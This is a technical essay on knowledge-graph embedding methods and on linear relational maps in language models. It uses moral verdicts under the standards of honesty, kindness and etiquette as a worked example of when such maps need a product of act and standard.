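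In *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2014) showed that if a fixed offset r fits a relation exactly, so that s + r = o for every related subject s and object o, then two subjects that share an object must have the same vector. Two objects that share a subject must also have the same vector, because s + r = o₁ and s + r = o₂ give o₁ = o₂.

In a many-to-many relation, these equalities lead to others. Suppose Ann plays the piano and the violin, and Ben plays the violin and the cello. Ann's two instruments must have the same vector, and so must Ben's, so all three instruments have the same vector. Ann and Ben must then have the same vector as each other, as must everyone else connected to them by a chain of shared instruments.

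An approximate fit avoids the collapse, but some error is unavoidable. If two valid objects are a distance D apart, then s + r is at least D/2 away from one of them, because its distances to the two add up to at least D.

An affine map can give two subjects the same object. This happens whenever W(s₁ − s₂) = 0, meaning that the subjects differ only in directions that W maps to zero. For example, if W keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, it sends both (3, 1) and (3, 7) to (3, 0). But an affine map can't give one subject two different objects, because Ws + b is a single vector and can't equal both o₁ and o₂. A nonlinear function of s would fail in the same way, so this failure is not evidence against linearity in particular.

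### Comparing only part of the object

Wang and colleagues' own method, TransH, handles the second half by ignoring part of the object as well. Each relation has a unit vector w, and the method removes the component along w from both subject and object before comparing them:

s − (w·s)w + d ≈ o − (w·o)w

where d is the relation's offset. With w = (0, 1) and d = (1, 0), the subject (1, 5) fits both (2, 3) and (2, −4), because only the first coordinate counts. In exchange, all the valid objects of a subject must lie on a line parallel to w.

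A later method, TransR, multiplies the subject and object vectors by a matrix M instead. *Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (2015) argues that TransR has the same problem with these relations as TransE. This is correct if M is invertible, because Mo₁ = Mo₂ then implies o₁ = o₂, but not if M discards some dimensions, because it can then map different objects to the same vector.

The table shows how often each method ranked the right object among its top ten on FB15k, a part of the Freebase knowledge graph with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. Both methods used 50 dimensions, and neither was penalized for ranking other known correct answers higher.

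| Type of relation | Share of relations | TransE | TransH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 24% | 43.7% | 63.7% |
| One-to-many | 23% | 19.7% | 30.1% |
| Many-to-one | 29% | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| Many-to-many | 24% | 50.0% | 60.8% |

TransE did worst when one subject had many objects, as the derivation suggests. But TransH improved most on one-to-one relations, where this problem doesn't arise. Wang and colleagues suggest that better vectors for some entities improve the rest of the graph. If they are right, the overall improvement is poor evidence for their explanation of TransE's failures. TransH reached 39.8% on one-to-many relations with 100 dimensions and a different way of choosing false triples.

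TransE also did better on many-to-many relations than on one-to-one relations, even though it can't fit many-to-many relations exactly. The test only requires the right object to be near s + r, and several objects can be near the same point. For the genre of the film *WALL-E*, TransE's top predictions included comedy, adventure and science fiction, but also stop motion, which is wrong.

### Scoring answers instead of matching vectors

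Language models can avoid this problem in a similar way, because they only need to produce a state h that gives the valid answers high scores u_o·h, not the vector of an answer. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025) examines how many dimensions h needs for this.

They use a construction from 1985 that works with surprisingly few. Number the possible answers t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give answer t the vector (1, t, t²). Suppose that of four answers, only 2 and 3 are valid. The state h = (−5.25, 5, −1) gives answer t the score

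−5.25 + 5t − t²

which is 0.75 for the two valid answers and −1.25 for the others. In general, a polynomial can change sign wherever valid and invalid answers meet, and each valid answer adds at most two such places. If no question has more than c valid answers, 2c + 1 dimensions are therefore enough, however many answers there are in total. Three valid answers need at most seven dimensions.

Reproducing a distribution, for example by giving all valid answers exactly the same probability, is harder than ranking. Badreddine and colleagues prove that it requires at least rank(Y) − 1 dimensions, where Y is a table with a row for each question, a column for each answer, and a 1 wherever the answer is valid. Ranking usually requires far fewer dimensions.

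These limits matter for databases with millions of entities, but hardly for a dozen verdict words in a model with 4,096 dimensions, unless the model places all its verdicts along one direction. In the one-dimensional example with three answers, only two of the six possible rankings can occur. Adding a constant to each answer's score allows at most four, because any two answers can swap places only once as h moves along the line. A single verdict direction therefore can't produce every ranking of "required", "permissible" and "forbidden".

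This shows only that a suitable h exists for each question. A linear relation also requires h to be an affine function of the subject's state, which the theorems do not guarantee.

#### Promoting several answers at once

Language models promote several answers at once. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct. Llama produced such lists for 73% of the countries, 13% of the artists and 15% of the actors.

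They then converted the output of each layer's attention and MLP into scores for the answers. From the middle layers on, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers at every step, including those the model had already given. From layer 28 on, attention lowered the scores of the answers already given.

So the model doesn't need a separate state for each valid answer. But each answer also depends on the previous ones, so a map from the subject alone could at best recover the set of candidates. Yan and Jia did not test whether such a map would be linear.

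### A painful truth under three standards

Unlike the cities in a list, the verdicts "acceptable" and "unacceptable" can both be right only if they answer different questions. Consider four remarks about the friend's novel. Let a₁ be 1 for a true remark and −1 for a false one, and let a₂ be 1 for a pleasant remark and −1 for a painful one. Suppose a remark's score is a₁ for honesty, a₂ for kindness, and a₂ − 0.5a₁ for etiquette, since a pleasant lie is the safest choice at a launch party. A positive score means "acceptable".

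| Remark | (a₁, a₂) | Honesty | Kindness | Etiquette | One map for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful truth | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.50 |
| Pleasant truth | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Painful lie | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.83 |
| Pleasant lie | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the linear map that minimizes the squared error over all three standards, which is their average. It gets 10 of the 12 verdicts right without any information about which standard applies. Both errors are verdicts on honesty, in the two cases where honesty conflicts with the other standards.

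The simplest way to include the standard is to add a constant for each one. Adding 0.6 whenever the question is about honesty makes the painful truth acceptable, which brings the total to 11. No choice of constants can reach 12, because the painful truth ranks above the pleasant lie on honesty and below it on kindness, and adding the same constant to both scores can't change their order.

TransE has exactly this limitation if each standard is a relation. When all entity vectors have length 1, expanding ‖s + r − o‖² shows that the ranking of objects depends only on

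s·o + r·o

so the act and the standard contribute separately. Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that their model can fail where subject, relation and object interact three ways, and it did worse than the best methods on a small dataset about kinship.

A separate map for each standard gets all 12 verdicts right. The weights are (1, 0) for honesty, (0, 1) for kindness and (−0.5, 1) for etiquette. However, every new standard needs a new map.

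A term that multiplies act and standard removes this drawback. Let k be a vector for the standard, a the vector for the act, and M a matrix:

score = kᵀMa

If M is the identity and k holds the weights just listed, this formula gives all 12 verdicts. It also covers standards that are not in the table. For example, an equal mixture of honesty and kindness, k = (0.5, 0.5), gives the painful truth and the pleasant lie a score of 0 each, so they tie.

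The formula is linear in the act when the standard is fixed. An experiment that tested only judgments of honesty, or only judgments of kindness, would therefore find a linear relation. The relation becomes nonlinear when both the act and the standard vary, because the model then has to compute a product, as it does when comparing a belief with an assertion.

### How a model might select the standard

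Knowledge-graph researchers have tried giving one relation several offsets. *TransG* (2015) starts from relations whose names cover more than one meaning. "Has part", for example, links a table to its leg and the Atlantic to New York Bay. TransG gives each meaning its own offset u_m and a weight π_m, and scores a triple by

Σ π_m exp(−‖s + u_m − o‖²)

On FB15k, it learned an average of 5.4 offsets per relation and ranked the right entity in the top ten 84.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for TransE. Part of the improvement may come from its 400 dimensions, since TransE had only 50.

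TransG can choose whichever offset best fits the triple, including the object. This is too permissive for verdicts, because if one offset leads to "acceptable" and another to "unacceptable", some standard will fit whichever verdict the model outputs. So the standard has to come from the question or the description of the act.

Language models have information about the standard a judgment uses. In the experiments of Liga and colleagues, the models named the same standard as the annotators 81 to 92% of the time, but removing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts only slightly. The small effect is unsurprising, since comforting a crying child is better than mocking one by almost any standard. A remark that is honest but unkind would be a more sensitive test.

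The experiments on factual maps suggest how to run this test. Rohweder and colleagues exchanged parts of the maps for a country's capital and its largest city, and found that the constant mostly determined which of the two questions was answered. It could do this by adding a fixed amount to the scores of Canberra, Ottawa and other capitals. A constant can't distinguish honesty from kindness in this way, because verdicts on both use the same two answers, and a constant that favors "acceptable" does so for every act.

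Rohweder and colleagues point out that the father and mother relations would be the strongest test of the exchange because their answers are of the same kind, but the maps for both reproduced only 7% of the model's answers. The test might be possible with verdicts. One could build one map from prompts about honesty and another from prompts about kindness, then exchange their matrices. If the verdict on the painful truth followed the matrix rather than the constant, the model's reading of the act would depend on the standard, as the product requires.

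### The number of possible answers

The toy example also shows that a map can score well on two-way verdicts while leaving out something essential. The same problem occurs with real relations. The table gives GPT-J results from Hernandez and colleagues. The last column rescales faithfulness F as (F − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of possible answers, so guessing each answer equally often scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

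| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation to age | 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Name to gender | 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Word to sentiment | 3 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Landmark to continent | 5 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

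Before rescaling, the map from occupations to ages looks somewhat better than the one from words to sentiment. Afterwards it looks worse.

In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues compared each relation's faithfulness with the value predicted by the entity lens, which reads out what a model associates with a subject before any question is asked. Faithfulness tended to be higher relative to the prediction when more subjects shared each answer (rank correlation 0.60). For example, it was 29 percentage points above the prediction for name to gender and 38 points below for person to father. They write that when there are very few possible answers, a map can be "faithful by elimination", without using any information about the subject. The name-to-gender map had a faithfulness of only 0.53, about the same as a coin flip, which was high only relative to a prediction that didn't account for there being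 two answers.

The number of possible answers doesn't fully explain the low scores for fathers and chief executives. Capitals reached 0.88 in OLMo even though each capital belongs to one country, and the past tense reached 0.95 in GPT-J with 76 possible answers. Another factor may be how weakly the model associates fathers and chief executives with their subjects.

Even high faithfulness is weak evidence of relational structure when the judgment is a yes-or-no verdict, because a single direction with a threshold could produce the same verdicts. Each correct match provides at most one bit of information, compared with about 4.6 bits for one of 24 capitals. Trained probes need even more caution, because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can fit any assignment of "yes" and "no" to 4,097 acts whose hidden states are in general position. Only the classifier's performance on new acts counts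 as evidence.

A more demanding test would use the question "What is wrong with this act?" and allow dozens of answers, such as theft, cruelty or breach of confidence. A good map would have to rank all the valid answers highly. If an act were both a theft and a breach of confidence, the experimenter would not have to choose one answer and could use the act to test how the map handles two.

### When people disagree

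Most datasets exclude judgments with more than one valid answer before the experiment begins. Hernandez and colleagues list one accepted answer per subject and note that this is too simple for some relations, such as the outside color of fruits. GPT-J gave the listed answer for about 12 of 22 test fruits and for all 16 test capitals. Some of the answers the researchers excluded may have been other colors that the fruit really has.

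Liga and colleagues deliberately filtered out disagreement by keeping only pairs on which at least four of five annotators agreed. This removed 9 of the 89 pairs written as moral and 6 of the 113 written for other standards, but none of the 40 descriptive pairs, so all the excluded pairs concerned conduct. The filter was sensible for testing whether moral verdicts use their own components, but it means the 81 to 92% agreement applies only to clear cases.

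Disagreement doesn't by itself rule out a linear map. If 60% of people find an act acceptable, the map can predict that percentage instead of a single verdict. A score of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, gives a probability of 60% after the softmax. A single verdict on this act would match at most 60% of individual answers.

The percentage can also combine two groups that each agree among themselves. Suppose that in one country it is polite to finish everything on your plate, and in another it is polite to leave a little, because an empty plate suggests that the host served too little food. If each country supplies half of the annotators, both acts get 50%, and a map that predicts 50% for each is perfectly calibrated but doesn't describe any annotator's view. Adding a constant for each country doesn't help, since the two countries rank the acts in opposite orders. The map has to include a product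 of act and country, just as it had to include a product of act and standard for the painful truth.

Liga and colleagues' five annotators were all fluent in English, and the study did not compare cultures. A direction that works on all their pairs could still produce judgments of table manners that match one country's norms, even for meals in other countries.

### Features with more than one dimension

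A set of verdicts under several standards has several dimensions, but each dimension may still be an ordinary direction. In the example of the novel, all four combinations of truth and pleasantness occur, so the two can vary independently, and a separate direction can represent each.

Some features can't be separated in this way. Researchers call a feature irreducibly multidimensional if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into separate features that occur at different times. The days of the week, which Lee and colleagues list among the counterexamples to the strong linear hypothesis, are the standard case. If a model arranges them evenly in a circle, day d has the coordinates

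(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

and neither coordinate alone reflects the order of the week. With Monday at d = 0, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate. The second coordinate is different for every day, but it places Thursday (0.43) between Monday (0) and Tuesday (0.78). The two coordinates also constrain each other, because their squares must add up to 1.

A relation between such features can nevertheless be linear. "The day after" rotates the circle by a seventh of a turn, and a rotation is multiplication by a fixed matrix:

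W = [[cos(2π/7), −sin(2π/7)], [sin(2π/7), cos(2π/7)]]

Multidimensional features therefore disprove the claim that every property has its own direction, but not the claim that relations are affine maps.

No one appears to have tested whether any moral judgment has this structure. The usual methods would probably miss it, because a difference of means always returns one direction, whatever the shape of the data. For example, subtracting the average weekday from the average weekend day would give a direction that separates the two quite well, so the experimenter would have no reason to suspect that the days form a circle.
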